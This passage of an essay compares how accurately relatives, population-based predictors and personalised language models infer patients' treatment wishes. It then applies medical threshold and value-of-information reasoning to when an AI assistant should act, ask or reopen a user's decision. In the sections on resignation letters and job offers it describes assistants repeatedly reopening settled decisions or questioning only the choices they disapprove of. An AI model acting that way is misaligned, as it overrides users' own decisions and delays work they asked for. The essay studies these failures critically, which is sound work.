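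Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients agree with one another. A Swiss survey of couples makes it possible to check. Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, analysed answers from 667 people aged 50 and over. Three of the questions were about medical treatment:

- 63.3% wanted doctors to try to resuscitate them if their heart or breathing stopped in their current state of health.
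- 94.6% wanted to forgo life-prolonging treatment if they were incapacitated and unlikely to recover.
- 59.1% would accept reduced awareness as the price of relief from unbearable symptoms.

When respondents guessed their partner's answers to these questions, they averaged 1.9 right out of 3. A stranger who gave the most common answer to each question would have averaged 2.17 (0.633 + 0.946 + 0.591).

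That comparison slightly understates the partners' accuracy, because they could say that they had no idea, which scored nothing. They gave an average of about 0.66 wrong answers, so when they did answer, they were right 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 0.66), or about 74%, of the time. The stranger would have been right 2.17 ÷ 3, or about 72%, of the time. On these three questions, partners who gave an answer were roughly two percentage points more accurate than the stranger.

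Most respondents overestimated how well they knew their partner's wishes. More than 80% said they knew them "rather well" or "very well", but the share of exactly correct answers ranged from 35% to 81% depending on the question. People who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well did do better, getting about half a question more right out of three than people who said they didn't know them well, though some of that difference may come from unsure people choosing "no idea". Even among those who felt they knew their partner's wishes, 42% were wrong about whether choosing where to die was important to their partner.

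When relatives wrongly predict what a patient would want, they tend to err towards more treatment. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, studied how this happens. They asked 153 people in relationships to imagine a life-threatening illness and a burdensome treatment that would either restore the patient's health or leave them alive but bedbound or unaware. The chance of success fell in steps from 90% to 10%, and participants marked the point at which they would no longer accept the treatment. In random order, they chose for themselves, chose for their partner, and predicted what their partner would choose.

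Participants' predictions of their partner's choices differed from their own choices by 1.9 percentage points, a gap that could easily be chance. But when they decided on their partner's behalf, they accepted treatment with a chance of success nearly 7 points lower than they would accept for themselves, and about 5 points lower than they had predicted their partner would accept.

People seem to make two mistakes. They predict that the other person wants what they want, and then they choose something more cautious than they predicted. Batteux and colleagues did not ask the partners what they wanted, so the experiment shows how people arrive at a guess but not how often the guess is right. Projecting one's own wishes is reasonable when two people are alike, but it fails when they differ, which is when the surrogate most needs to know what the other person wants. An assistant has no wishes about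 its own medical care to project, but its defaults can have a similar effect, for instance if it assumes that every user wants validation.

### Does talking about it help?

The evidence conflicts on whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes more accurately when the two have discussed them. Shalowitz and colleagues report that explicit discussion of treatment preferences did not make surrogates more accurate. However, the table compiled by Clayton and colleagues includes two studies by Sulmasy and colleagues that did find a link. The 1994 study, of 50 pairs, linked earlier discussion to a 29% increase in accuracy. In the 1998 study, of 300 pairs, the odds that a surrogate was right were 1.89 times as high if the patient had talked to them in detail about end-of-life care. For a surrogate who would otherwise be right 60% of the time, that would mean a rise to about 74%.

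Two much larger studies by Moorman and colleagues, with 2,750 couples, found no such benefit. In the first, people whose partners had discussed their wishes were less likely to say they were unsure what those wishes were, but no more likely to predict them correctly. In the second, couples who had talked informally or appointed each other to make decisions predicted no more accurately than other couples.

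One explanation is that the studies counted different kinds of conversation. Sulmasy's second study asked about detailed discussions, while a couple can count as having discussed the end of life after agreeing over dinner that neither wants to be "a vegetable". A surrogate can't tell from that remark whether to accept antibiotics for pneumonia. Two small experiments fit this explanation. In one, surrogates predicted more accurately after listening to the patient discuss values with a researcher. In the other, with only 14 pairs, every surrogate who watched a video of someone with advanced dementia predicted correctly, compared with a third of those who only heard a description. But couples who talk in detail may also be closer or more alike to begin with, so the size of any effect is uncertain.

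Talking does seem to make people feel surer. In the experiment by Batteux and colleagues, people who had discussed the subject felt they knew more about their partner's wishes, and those who felt they knew more were more confident that they had decided correctly. But they were no more likely to follow their own prediction of what the partner would choose.

### Predicting from the group

If relatives barely beat the most common answer, a computer that knows the most common answer might do just as well. The proposed program is called the Patient Preference Predictor. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, trace the idea to 2007 and credit Annette Rid and David Wendler with the formal proposal in 2014. It would work like this:

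1. Researchers survey a large sample of the public. They ask which treatments people would want in various medical situations, and record facts such as age, sex, education and religion.
2. They fit a statistical model that links those facts to the answers.
3. When a patient cannot decide and has left no instructions, a doctor enters the patient's details and medical condition.
4. The program estimates the probability that the patient would want the treatment. It might report, for example, that 90% of similar people would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia if they had severe Alzheimer's disease.

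Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the result. It could inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, settle the decision unless a relative objects, or settle the decision unless there is a compelling reason to think it wrong for this patient.

A program that predicts a patient's choice from what similar patients want is more accurate when those patients agree more. If a share *p* of a group wants a treatment, predicting the majority's choice for everyone is right for the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*. Personal details help only when they divide people into groups that agree more among themselves. Suppose half of patients are older and half are younger, and 80% of the older patients and 40% of the younger ones want a treatment. Predicting "yes" for everyone is right 60% of the time. Predicting "yes" for the older patients and "no" for the younger ones is right (80% + 60%) ÷ 2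 = 70% of the time. The older patients who would refuse still get the wrong prediction, which is unfair to them.

Shalowitz and colleagues ran the first test with a much simpler rule that was the same for every patient. They inferred from American opinion polls that most people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise don't. They applied this rule to scenarios from the earlier studies of surrogates. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and the surrogates were right in 78.4%.

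The test favoured the rule somewhat. The researchers left out scenarios that the polls did not cover, and where a scenario gave no figures, they judged the patient's prospects by whether the description was positive or negative. The rest were probably easier than average, since surrogates scored ten points higher on them than in the review as a whole. Even so, relatives who knew the patient did no better than a one-sentence rule about the average American.

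Starke and colleagues published the first version that used machine learning in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025). They used data on 1,811 Swiss participants in the same European survey that Meier and colleagues used. Their best average accuracy was 70.6%, according to *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026). That is slightly above the 68% for relatives in the review of 16 studies, but those relatives answered different questions about different patients.

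A program's accuracy is better judged against the base rate, because the accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether the program has learned anything about individuals. On the Swiss survey's resuscitation question, answering "yes" for everyone would be right about 63% of the time, so 70.6% would be a modest improvement. On its question about life-prolonging treatment, nearly 95% of people agreed, so 70.6% would be much worse than predicting the majority answer for everyone.

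Language models have been tested in similar ways. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 50 artificial patients generated from the responses of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, health side effects and cost. In the first two experiments, GPT-4 received 28 of a patient's choices and predicted the other 20. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues wrote that earlier work with models such as GPT-4 predicted the choices of average patients with about 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. They considered it unclear whether models could predict the choices of individuals whose priorities differ from the average, which is the more important test for an assistant.

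### A model of one person

Critics of the group predictor object that it ignores the patient's own reasons. A woman's age and education may predict that she would refuse a feeding tube, but they are not her reasons for refusing it. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed the P4, a version that learns from the individual.

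The P4 would start with a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of general text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers would then fine-tune the model, meaning train it further, on the patient's own emails, blog posts, social media activity and medical records. This would shift its predictions towards what the patient tends to write. Developers could give some sources more weight, such as medical records over shopping history, by training on them more times.

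When the patient could no longer decide, doctors and relatives would ask the model to estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how they would want others to make the decision, including how much say to give the family. Earp and colleagues also suggest collecting better material while people are well, for instance through questionnaires about hypothetical treatments or phone games that make them choose between competing goods.

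Earp's team had not completed and formally tested a detailed prototype by April 2026, so the P4 has no accuracy figure of its own. In their 2026 paper, they describe the Swiss program as a preliminary prototype similar to the P4, but with different methods. The Swiss program learned from a population survey, so we can't infer much from its score about what a model could learn from one person's emails.

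### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that the P4 would fail even if it worked as designed. Its supporters want it to be accurate and to base its answers on evidence about the individual, because using individual evidence is meant to make it more respectful than the group predictor. Marchegiani asks where that evidence would come from.

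Suppose Alice is unconscious after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. If she messaged a close friend a month ago that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and hooked to a machine, the P4 might correctly answer that she would refuse life support. But her family wouldn't need the P4, because they could read the message themselves. They would also see that it was recent, serious and part of a long conversation, all of which is lost in fine-tuning.

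If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, but from patterns in its general training, which makes it a group predictor that writes like Alice. Marchegiani calls this unhelpful and misleading, because readers can't tell whether the answer came from Alice's messages or from everyone else's.

Marchegiani thinks the most realistic case is a mixed one, such as Alice's. For most of her life, Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view to her family and online. She has recently told one friend that she has doubts, but she hides them from her family. A model that learns from frequency will probably reproduce the older view, because she expressed it far more often. Giving private messages extra weight wouldn't help, since she expressed both views in private.

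Marchegiani's alternative is a search tool, the Patient Preference Retriever. It would search Alice's messages for anything relevant to the decision and show her exact words, with the date, the setting and a link to the original. Her family and doctors would then judge what the messages mean. Marchegiani accepts that this exposes more of Alice's private life, and other people's, than a P4 would. For example, a search for her views on life support might reveal an affair.

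Earp and colleagues published their defence of the P4 a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, but they responded to several of the same objections, which other critics had already raised. One objection is that a model will fall back on its general training. They say that this depends on how developers fine-tune it and that only testing will show how far it happens. Another is that the model's reasoning is hidden. They suggest that it could give reasons that people can check, such as that John wrote to a friend in June 1990 that he would never want to live in the state his friend's father was in. They also insist on comparing the P4 with relatives, who make many mistakes, and point out that some patients have no relatives to ask.

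Marchegiani's argument about reasons is more convincing. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that language models sometimes invent things, and a family under strain might not think to check whether John's email exists. A tool that shows the email itself avoids this problem. A developer could also combine the two approaches by having a model show the passages it found alongside its prediction.

The dilemma is weaker where it divides a patient's writing into relevant and irrelevant. Marchegiani's own illustration of what the search tool might find for Alice has three items against treatment, including her registration as an organ donor. It also has three in favour, including a message that she doesn't want to leave her children and an email in which she calls her faith a big part of who she is. No single item settles the question, so somebody has to weigh them together. The P4's supporters expect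 a model to do this better than relatives can. Relatives' record makes that expectation reasonable, but no test has yet confirmed it.

Marchegiani's argument also depends heavily on the word "unhelpful." The test by Shalowitz and colleagues showed that a program using only what most people want could predict Alice's wishes about as accurately as her husband could. Marchegiani can call it unhelpful only because, on this view, a prediction has to be based on Alice's own values as well as being right. Someone who cared only about giving patients what they would have chosen might accept a good guess based on what most people want.

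It is also unclear what counts as a correct prediction. Earp and colleagues say that the P4 should identify the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even where the patient would have chosen otherwise. Their example is a patient who would have refused a drip only out of a morbid fear of needles. Yet they endorse the usual test of a predictor, which compares its predictions with what healthy people say they would choose. If this patient had said they would refuse the drip, the test would mark a model wrong for correctly identifying the drip as the better fit with their values. Funer and Hempeler avoid this problem by preferring, wherever possible, what the patient has deliberately decided and recorded. A recorded decision is direct evidence of what the patient chose, whereas even a usually accurate prediction is indirect evidence. Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people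 make and record such decisions before they fall ill. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors have encouraged people to do this for decades with limited success.

### Chat histories and memory

An assistant that can draw on earlier conversations is much like a P4, but uses chats instead of emails. Both sides of the dispute discuss an experiment by Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google DeepMind that is relevant to how well this could work. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 people for about two hours about their lives, from childhood memories to views on immigration. The researchers then had a language model use each interview transcript to answer survey questions as that person would.

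The main result, about 85%, is the model's accuracy in matching participants' answers divided by the participants' own consistency when they took the same survey twice, two weeks apart. Marchegiani treats it instead as the share of preferences that the model inferred correctly, and Earp and colleagues suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. If participants had repeated 80% of their answers, the model would have matched 0.85 × 0.80 = 68% of them, the same as the figure for relatives in the review of 16 studies. The 80% is hypothetical, and the survey asked about social attitudes, not treatment decisions. But nobody has adjusted the relatives' score for patients who change their minds, so comparing 85% with 68% isn't fair.

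Marchegiani also argues that the experiment is weak evidence about the P4, because the model was given the whole transcript and was not fine-tuned. Years of emails would not fit into a model's input as the transcript did. This objection matters less for an assistant with memory, which can look up a few old messages and read them alongside the new one, much as the model read the interviews.

The bigger difference is that Park's participants spent two hours answering an interviewer's questions about themselves, whereas people mostly talk to an assistant to get something done, such as fixing a spreadsheet or wording a birthday message, and reveal their values only incidentally. Some of what they write isn't about them at all. Someone who asks how to leave a controlling husband may be writing a novel or worried about a sister. A model would probably learn less about a person from a hundred such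 chats than from one good interview, even though the chats contain more words.

An assistant can miss a change of mind like Alice's. Suppose a user complained about their job in thirty conversations over the winter, then mentioned once, last week, that the new manager had made things better. If the assistant goes by how often the user has said something, it will infer that they want to leave. If it keeps only a short note, such as "wants to quit", it will also have lost the date. An assistant that can find the original messages can see that the complaints stopped when the old manager left. If the user asks for a resignation letter on Monday, it then has good reason to doubt that the winter's complaints explain the request. It still can't tell from those messages what the reason is, which might be another job, a row on Friday or a partner's move to another city.

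## Which misreading does more harm?

Relatives misjudge a patient's wishes about a third of the time, and an assistant will sometimes misread its users too. It might assume a user has made a decision when they haven't, and send a resignation letter for someone still thinking about quitting. It might also miss that a user has already decided, and urge someone who signed with another employer last week to talk to their manager first. How much harm each mistake does depends on the decision, so an assistant that only tried to guess right as often as possible would serve some users badly.

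Doctors make similar mistakes when they judge whether a patient is able to decide. A patient wrongly judged able is left unprotected, and one wrongly judged unable loses the power to direct their own life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes both mistakes as moral failures.

### Treating an open question as decided

Intensive care has some of the starkest cases, because doctors often have to start treatment before they know what the patient wants. Sviri, Nagata and colleagues (2026) review the evidence on patients aged 80 and over in *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*. In one study, families said that keeping the patient comfortable, with as little suffering as possible, mattered most and preserving life at all costs mattered least. Yet about 30% of the patients received life-prolonging treatment for more than a week,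 and half of those died in hospital. In another study, patients' stated wishes about end-of-life care matched the orders in their medical records only 30% of the time.

Some patients like these have never formed a view, so the hospital follows its routine. Others have decided, but the staff don't act on their decision. The patient bears the discomfort in either case, and at least a third of relatives who make such decisions feel stress, guilt or doubt about them, typically for months and sometimes for years. Switching off a ventilator doesn't undo the week the patient has already spent on it. Doctors may never learn of the mistake either, because many of these patients die without being able to say what they would have wanted. Even Susan's case prompted no inquiry, though she lived to regret her mastectomy.

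Withholding treatment from someone who wanted it is usually harder to undo than treating someone who didn't. In a European study of 5,021 patients aged 80 and over, doctors withdrew life support from about 12%, and 93% of those patients died within 30 days. They were frailer and sicker than the others, so most would probably have died anyway. But if a doctor had misread one patient's wishes, there would have been little time to find out.

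Shipsides, Ruck Keene and Martin (2023), in *Risk and Capacity*, discuss a case of this kind, *Arskaya v Ukraine*. A man with symptoms of a mental disorder repeatedly refused life-saving treatment. His doctors took the refusals at face value, and he died. The European Court of Human Rights found a breach of the right to life, because the doctors should have established whether the refusals were valid before relying on them.

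No default avoids both kinds of harm. Shalowitz and colleagues cite a national survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A hospital that always continued treatment would go against the wishes of most of them, and one that always stopped could go against the wishes of as many as a quarter.

In practice, doctors may err towards treatment. In the Dutch study of pancreatic cancer, Graus and colleagues found that 91% of patients who preferred the most intensive chemotherapy got it, compared with 44% of those who preferred supportive care only. The second group was very small, and some patients in it may have changed their minds after another talk with the doctor, so this is weak evidence that anyone received treatment they didn't want.

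### Treating a decided question as open

Suppose a patient with advanced cancer has refused chemotherapy, and a different doctor raises it at every visit. Each conversation takes a few minutes and causes some distress, and the patient may start to dread appointments or stop trusting the clinic. *Capacity Reconceptualized* (2024) argues that doctors wrongly see capacity evaluations as harmless. It proposes treating them as challenges to the patient that have their own risks and side effects, and avoiding them when they are unlikely to change the treatment.

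Some of the professionals in *Mental capacity assessment in the multi-professional real world* felt uneasy that even starting an assessment might be paternalistic. Others thought it right to question someone's capacity when the risk was high. Draft guidance for England and Wales tries to accommodate both views by separating "considering" someone's capacity from "assessing" it. An assistant can likewise privately consider whether a user has really decided, which doesn't burden the user until the assistant says something about it.

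Reopening a decision can also stop it from taking effect. A competent woman known as Miss B refused the ventilator that was keeping her alive, but an English court had to rule before it could be switched off. She stayed on it while others treated her decision as unresolved.

Users usually notice at once when an assistant reopens a decision they have already made, and they can often correct it in a sentence ("Yes, I'm sure, I've signed the contract"). But someone who resigned too early with an assistant's help may blame only themselves. A developer who relied on complaints would therefore probably hear a lot about unnecessary questions and very little about resignation letters written too soon.

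Doctors may still need to ask more than once, because seriously ill patients' wishes do change. Checking again after a year or a serious change in health is reasonable, but asking every fortnight because the doctor dislikes the answer is much harder to justify.

### A threshold for acting

How sure should an assistant be before it acts? Let *p* be the chance that the user's stance is settled, *A* the loss from acting on an open stance, and *B* the loss from reopening a settled one. Assume for simplicity that the assistant does no harm when it reads the user correctly. Then:

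- expected loss from acting = (1 − *p*) × *A*
- expected loss from reopening = *p* × *B*

Acting is better when (1 − *p*) × *A* is less than *p* × *B*. Adding *p* × *A* to both sides gives *A* < *p* × (*A* + *B*), so the assistant should act when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*)

If acting too early and reopening a settled question are equally bad, the assistant needs to be 50% sure that the user has settled before it acts. If acting too early is four times as bad, it needs to be 80% sure, which means that settled users must outnumber the rest by four to one.

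Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed this approach for doctors who have to decide about treatment while unsure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write out the classic result. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above

1 / (1 + benefit/harm)

where the benefit is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease and the harm is what it costs a patient who doesn't. Multiplying top and bottom by the harm turns this into harm / (harm + benefit), which has the same form as *A* / (*A* + *B*). Treating a healthy patient corresponds to acting on an open stance, and leaving a sick one untreated corresponds to reopening a settled one. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) also sets out when a doctor should order a test first, much as an assistant might ask a brief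 question before doing either.

Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the original model did not explicitly include the decision-maker's own values, and they add a factor for how much the patient minds the harm of treatment relative to the harm of the disease. Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 3% of patients and prevents serious harm in 20% of those who have a clot. A patient who minds both harms equally should take it if the chance of a clot is above 3 ÷ 20, or 15%. For a patient who minds bleeding twice as much as the harm from the clot, the threshold is 30%. An assistant should likewise estimate *A* and *B* as the user would weigh them, which is difficult if it doesn't know what the user cares about.

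### The resignation letter

Suppose an assistant has access to a user's email and could send their resignation. If it sends the resignation when the user hadn't decided, they might lose their income or have to beg their manager to disregard it, a loss we can set at 20. If it presses the user to think again when they had already decided, it irritates and delays them, a loss we can set at 5. The threshold is 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.8.

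Now suppose the assistant only writes a draft. An undecided user can leave it unsent and loses little, so *A* might be 2. The threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 5) = 2/7, or about 0.29.

These figures are illustrative, and only the ratio between *A* and *B* affects the threshold. Combined with the earlier made-up chances that a user is settled, shown here in brackets, they give these expected losses:

| What the user writes | Send the letter | Write a draft | Reopen the decision |
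|---|---|---|---|
| "I've decided" (67%) | 6.7 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| Mentions a signed contract (94%) | 1.3 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

The assistant should write the draft for either user, but should send the letter only for the one with the contract. So the same words from the same person can be enough evidence for one action but not for another. When an assistant is unsure about a user, making its action easier to undo will often help more than trying to guess better. Intensive care doctors do something similar in a time-limited trial, where they start treatment for an agreed period, see how the patient responds, and reconsider with the family whether to continue.

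*A* = 2 can understate the harm of a draft, because a polished letter may tip an undecided person into sending it. If one undecided user in ten sent the letter for that reason and lost a further 20, *A* would be 2 + (0.1 × 20) = 4, and the threshold would rise to 4/9, or 0.44. "I've decided" would still be enough for a draft, but a vaguer request might not be.

*B* can also be larger than it looks. Someone who has spent a year working up the courage to leave a bullying manager might lose their nerve when an assistant asks them to reconsider, and stay another year. If *B* were 40, the threshold for sending the letter would be 20 / (20 + 40), or 0.33.

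A weakness of the formula is that it adds up losses across different people. Suppose 100 users send the same message and 85 of them are settled. Sending every letter causes a total loss of 15 × 20 = 300, and reopening every decision causes a loss of 85 × 5 = 425, so the formula favours sending. But the 15 unsettled users then bear the whole loss, to spare the other 85 a nuisance. A developer could reasonably decide that no amount of irritation avoided justifies putting someone out of work, and require more certainty than the formula does.

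### Should the stakes raise the standard?

Medical ethicists have argued since the 1980s about whether doctors should judge a patient's capacity more strictly when the stakes are higher. A US presidential commission suggested in 1982 that patients need less capacity when a decision has minor consequences. Buchanan and Brock (1986), who had worked on the commission's report, defended the same view in *Deciding for Others*. They argued that the standard should depend partly on the expected harm or benefit of following the patient's choice, an approach that became known as the sliding scale. A patient choosing between two similar antibiotics would need to understand very little, while one who wanted to stop life-sustaining treatment would need to understand and reason well.

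One argument for it uses the same two kinds of error as the threshold formula. As the risk rises, wrongly letting an incapable patient decide becomes more harmful relative to wrongly overruling a capable one, so doctors should be more willing to risk overruling a capable patient.

Supporters of a sliding scale disagree about what should rise with the stakes. Shipsides and colleagues separate three versions. For example, two investors might be recovering from head injuries, one of whom wants to gamble a tiny part of his savings and the other nearly everything. An assessor could require the second man to have greater ability, require stronger evidence that he has the same ability, or spend more time and effort finding out whether he has it. The threshold formula is a version of the second approach, because it leaves the meaning of "settled" unchanged and varies how sure the assistant has to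 be.

*Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications on the subject. For riskier decisions, 22 supported raising the ability required, 12 supported raising only the evidence or confidence required, and 7 supported neither. Some writers doubt that the first two positions differ in practice.

A psychiatrist interviewed for *Difficult Capacity Cases* described a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing. Another assessor had found that she lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech and language therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than the staff had thought, and the psychiatrist found that she had capacity. If the lower estimate of the risk changed the finding, she gained the right to choose her meals without any change in her abilities, although the two assessors may just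 have judged her differently.

The sliding scale risks paternalism, because a doctor who thinks a choice is dangerous can keep raising the standard until the patient fails. In *Risk-Sensitive Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, Kim and Berens (2023) compare the scale with a fixed threshold set midway between its low-risk and high-risk standards. The sliding scale wrongly overrules a larger number of capable people in high-risk decisions, while the fixed threshold does so in low-risk ones. Because low-risk decisions are far more common, Kim and Berens conclude that the fixed threshold would wrongly overrule more people in total. This is a good reply to the general charge of paternalism, but it is less comforting to a capable patient whom doctors overrule on a life-or-death decision.

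### Able to accept but not to refuse

Mark Wicclair raised a different objection in 1991. Suppose a treatment is safe and the patient will die of the illness without it. Accepting carries little risk and refusing carries a great deal, so under the sliding scale the patient needs little ability to accept the treatment but much more to refuse it. The same patient could be competent to accept and, at the same time, incompetent to refuse. Wicclair found this odd because choosing either option properly requires understanding and weighing both.

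*The Inadequacy of Incompetence* (Culver and Gert, 1990) describes a severely depressed patient who refuses food, fluids and electroconvulsive therapy because he wants to die. He has no delusions and understands that his doctors expect the therapy to work. If his mood lifted slightly and he agreed to treatment, they would go ahead without questioning his competence. If he changed his mind again just before they inserted a drip, they would overrule him, even though his understanding had not changed.

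Culver and Gert think the doctors should overrule the man because his decision is seriously irrational, since it will kill him and benefit nobody. They would say so openly rather than call him incompetent, which is the usual explanation. To test that explanation, they ask what he could do to prove his competence while still refusing. If there is nothing, the doctors are judging his decision and presenting that judgment as a fact about him.

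Berens and Kim set out several replies to Wicclair from defenders of the sliding scale. Buchanan and Brock accept the asymmetry as a consequence of their view. Brock later argued that accepting and refusing are separate decisions, because a person reaches them by different reasoning. This seems to me a weak defence of different standards, since someone torn between the two may weigh exactly the same considerations and narrowly choose either one.

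Other defenders apply the asymmetry only to the decision to assess capacity. Brudney and Siegler argue that the greater the risk to the patient, the more reason a doctor has to think about capacity at all. Den Hartogh adds that a refusal may prompt an assessment where consent would not, but if the patient fails it, their consent would be no more valid than their refusal. This answers Wicclair's point about logic, but in practice incapable patients who happen to agree with their doctors may never be assessed.

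English law reaches a similar position, according to Shipsides and colleagues. A patient must be able to understand and weigh the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way, so the test is the same for accepting and refusing. Courts decide on the balance of probabilities whether someone lacks capacity, however serious the consequences. Risk matters indirectly, because a dangerous decision usually involves more information and doctors must check more carefully before relying on it.

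### Questioning only the choices it dislikes

An assistant can reproduce Wicclair's problem even if it has no theory of capacity. Suppose two users each have a job offer in another city and must reply by Friday. One asks the assistant to write an acceptance letter, and the other asks for a refusal. They sound equally sure, and neither reply can be taken back. If the assistant asks only the first user to reconsider because it thinks moving is unwise, its reason for asking has little to do with whether either user has decided.

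Questioning only one side can change what people do even if the assistant never argues for anything. Suppose 100 undecided users ask for a letter, half to accept and half to decline, and one in five switches when asked to reconsider. If the assistant questions everyone, ten switch in each direction and the split stays at 50 to 50. If it questions only those who want to accept, 40 accept and 60 decline. The users who asked to decline also get no help noticing that they were undecided.

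Treating two choices differently is sometimes justified. Resigning is hard to undo, while staying in a job for another month usually leaves the option of resigning later, so *A* is larger for the resignation. But an assistant's estimate of *A* can simply reflect its disapproval of a choice. Elyn Saks made this objection to the sliding scale in 1991, when she asked "who is to define harm?" Someone who values being near their parents and someone who values adventure will disagree about which letter is dangerous.

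Buchanan and Brock argued that doctors' recommendations usually serve their patients' interests, so a refusal gives some reason to look more closely. This reasoning is plausible when a user with type 1 diabetes plans to stop taking insulin, since nearly everyone would count the result as harm. It is much less plausible when a user plans to move to another city, because the assistant has only a few sentences about the user's life and no record of being right comparable to doctors'.

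A developer could test for this by giving the assistant pairs of requests in which the user has chosen different options but the stakes and signs of indecision are the same. If the assistant questions one choice much more often than the other, it is probably reacting to the choice itself. Culver and Gert's advice to doctors would also apply. If the assistant thinks a user is about to make a mistake, it should explain why, for example by pointing out a lost bonus, without suggesting that the user is undecided.

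## When is a question worth its cost?

An assistant that is unsure whether a user has decided can ask. Asking is milder than urging the user to reconsider. The question can be as short as "Shall I send this now, or do you want to look at it first?", and a user who has decided can answer in a word. But it still takes some of their attention, and the answer may not change what the assistant does.

Take the assistant that can send a resignation by email. Sending an undecided user's letter still loses *A* = 20, and reopening a settled user's decision loses *B* = 5. Suppose there is a 90% chance that this user has settled (*p* = 0.9). That is above the threshold of 0.8, so an assistant that couldn't ask should send the letter. The expected losses are:

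- send: 0.1 × 20 = 2
- reopen: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

If a question always got a true answer, the assistant could send the letter for settled users, help the others think, and lose nothing. A perfect answer is therefore worth 2, and no question about whether the user has settled can be worth more than that.

People don't always answer truthfully. Suppose settled users always say they are sure, but undecided users admit their doubts only 60% of the time. If 10 of 100 users are undecided, six admit it, and the assistant sends 94 letters, four of them wrongly. The expected loss is then 4 × 20 ÷ 100 = 0.8, compared with 2 without asking, so the question is worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. If the time and annoyance of answering amount to a loss of 0.5, the assistant should ask.

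If the assistant is only writing a draft (*A* = 2), going ahead without asking loses 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on average. Even a perfect answer is worth only 0.2, which is less than the question's cost. So the assistant should write the draft first and ask before sending it.

Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information:

value of a question = expected result of deciding after the answer − expected result of deciding now

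A question is worth asking if its value is greater than its cost, an idea Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961).

### Two thresholds

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research brought this reasoning into interface design in 1999. His *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* lists twelve principles for software that acts on guesses about its users. The fifth is that the software should resolve important uncertainties by asking the user, while taking into account that a question may bother them needlessly.

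Horvitz's example is LookOut, a program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. After training on about 1,000 messages, it used the words of an email to estimate how likely the user was to want the calendar. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. Asking is usually less annoying than an unwanted appointment but less convenient than a wanted one, so it is the best choice when the probability is in the middle range. Users could set both the threshold between doing nothing and asking and the threshold between asking and acting.

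In the resignation case, suppose again that undecided users admit their doubts 60% of the time, and that asking has a cost of 0.5. The assistant should then ask when the chance that the user has settled on resigning is between about 65% and 96%. Below that range, it should go straight to helping the user think, and above that range, it should send the letter. If undecided users always admitted their doubts, the range would widen to between 10% and 97.5%.

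How disruptive a question is also depends on when it comes. Horvitz found that people took longer to be ready for scheduling help when a message was long, so LookOut waited longer before offering it. When the program couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week. An assistant can make a similar compromise by writing a draft and leaving it unsent.

### Why being unsure is not enough

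An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure, and chooses the questions that reduce its uncertainty most, can waste the user's time. Suppose the chance that a user has settled is 50%, so the assistant is as unsure as it can be. With the same 60% candour, a user who says "I'm sure" has a 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 71% chance of having settled. That is still below the 80% needed to send the letter. The question reduces uncertainty but doesn't help, because the assistant would help the user think again whatever the answer was.

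Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a test around this difference. In one of their 43 planning tasks, an assistant plans rides for two vehicles, and a person knows facts that are missing from the records. One fact, that vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, changes the best plan. Another, that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, sounds just as important, but the best plan is the same whether or not it is true. Tang and colleagues call this second kind of fact a twin. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they were only slightly better at finding useful facts than useless ones.

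A common alternative is to ask until the model's confidence reaches a fixed level, but the right level depends on the stakes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Value of Information* with a guessing game in which the model either identified an animal for 1 point or diagnosed a disease for 10. A model that is 80% sure has much more to gain from another question about the disease than about the animal.

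Their method had a language model estimate how much each possible question would improve its final choice, then subtract a fixed cost. Across this guessing game, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Both exceptions occurred in the guessing game with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, when questions cost more. At a cost of 0.05 per question, the method scored 5.01 against 3.65 for the best alternative, but at 0.10 it scored 1.38 against 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, while the best alternative asked nothing and scored zero.

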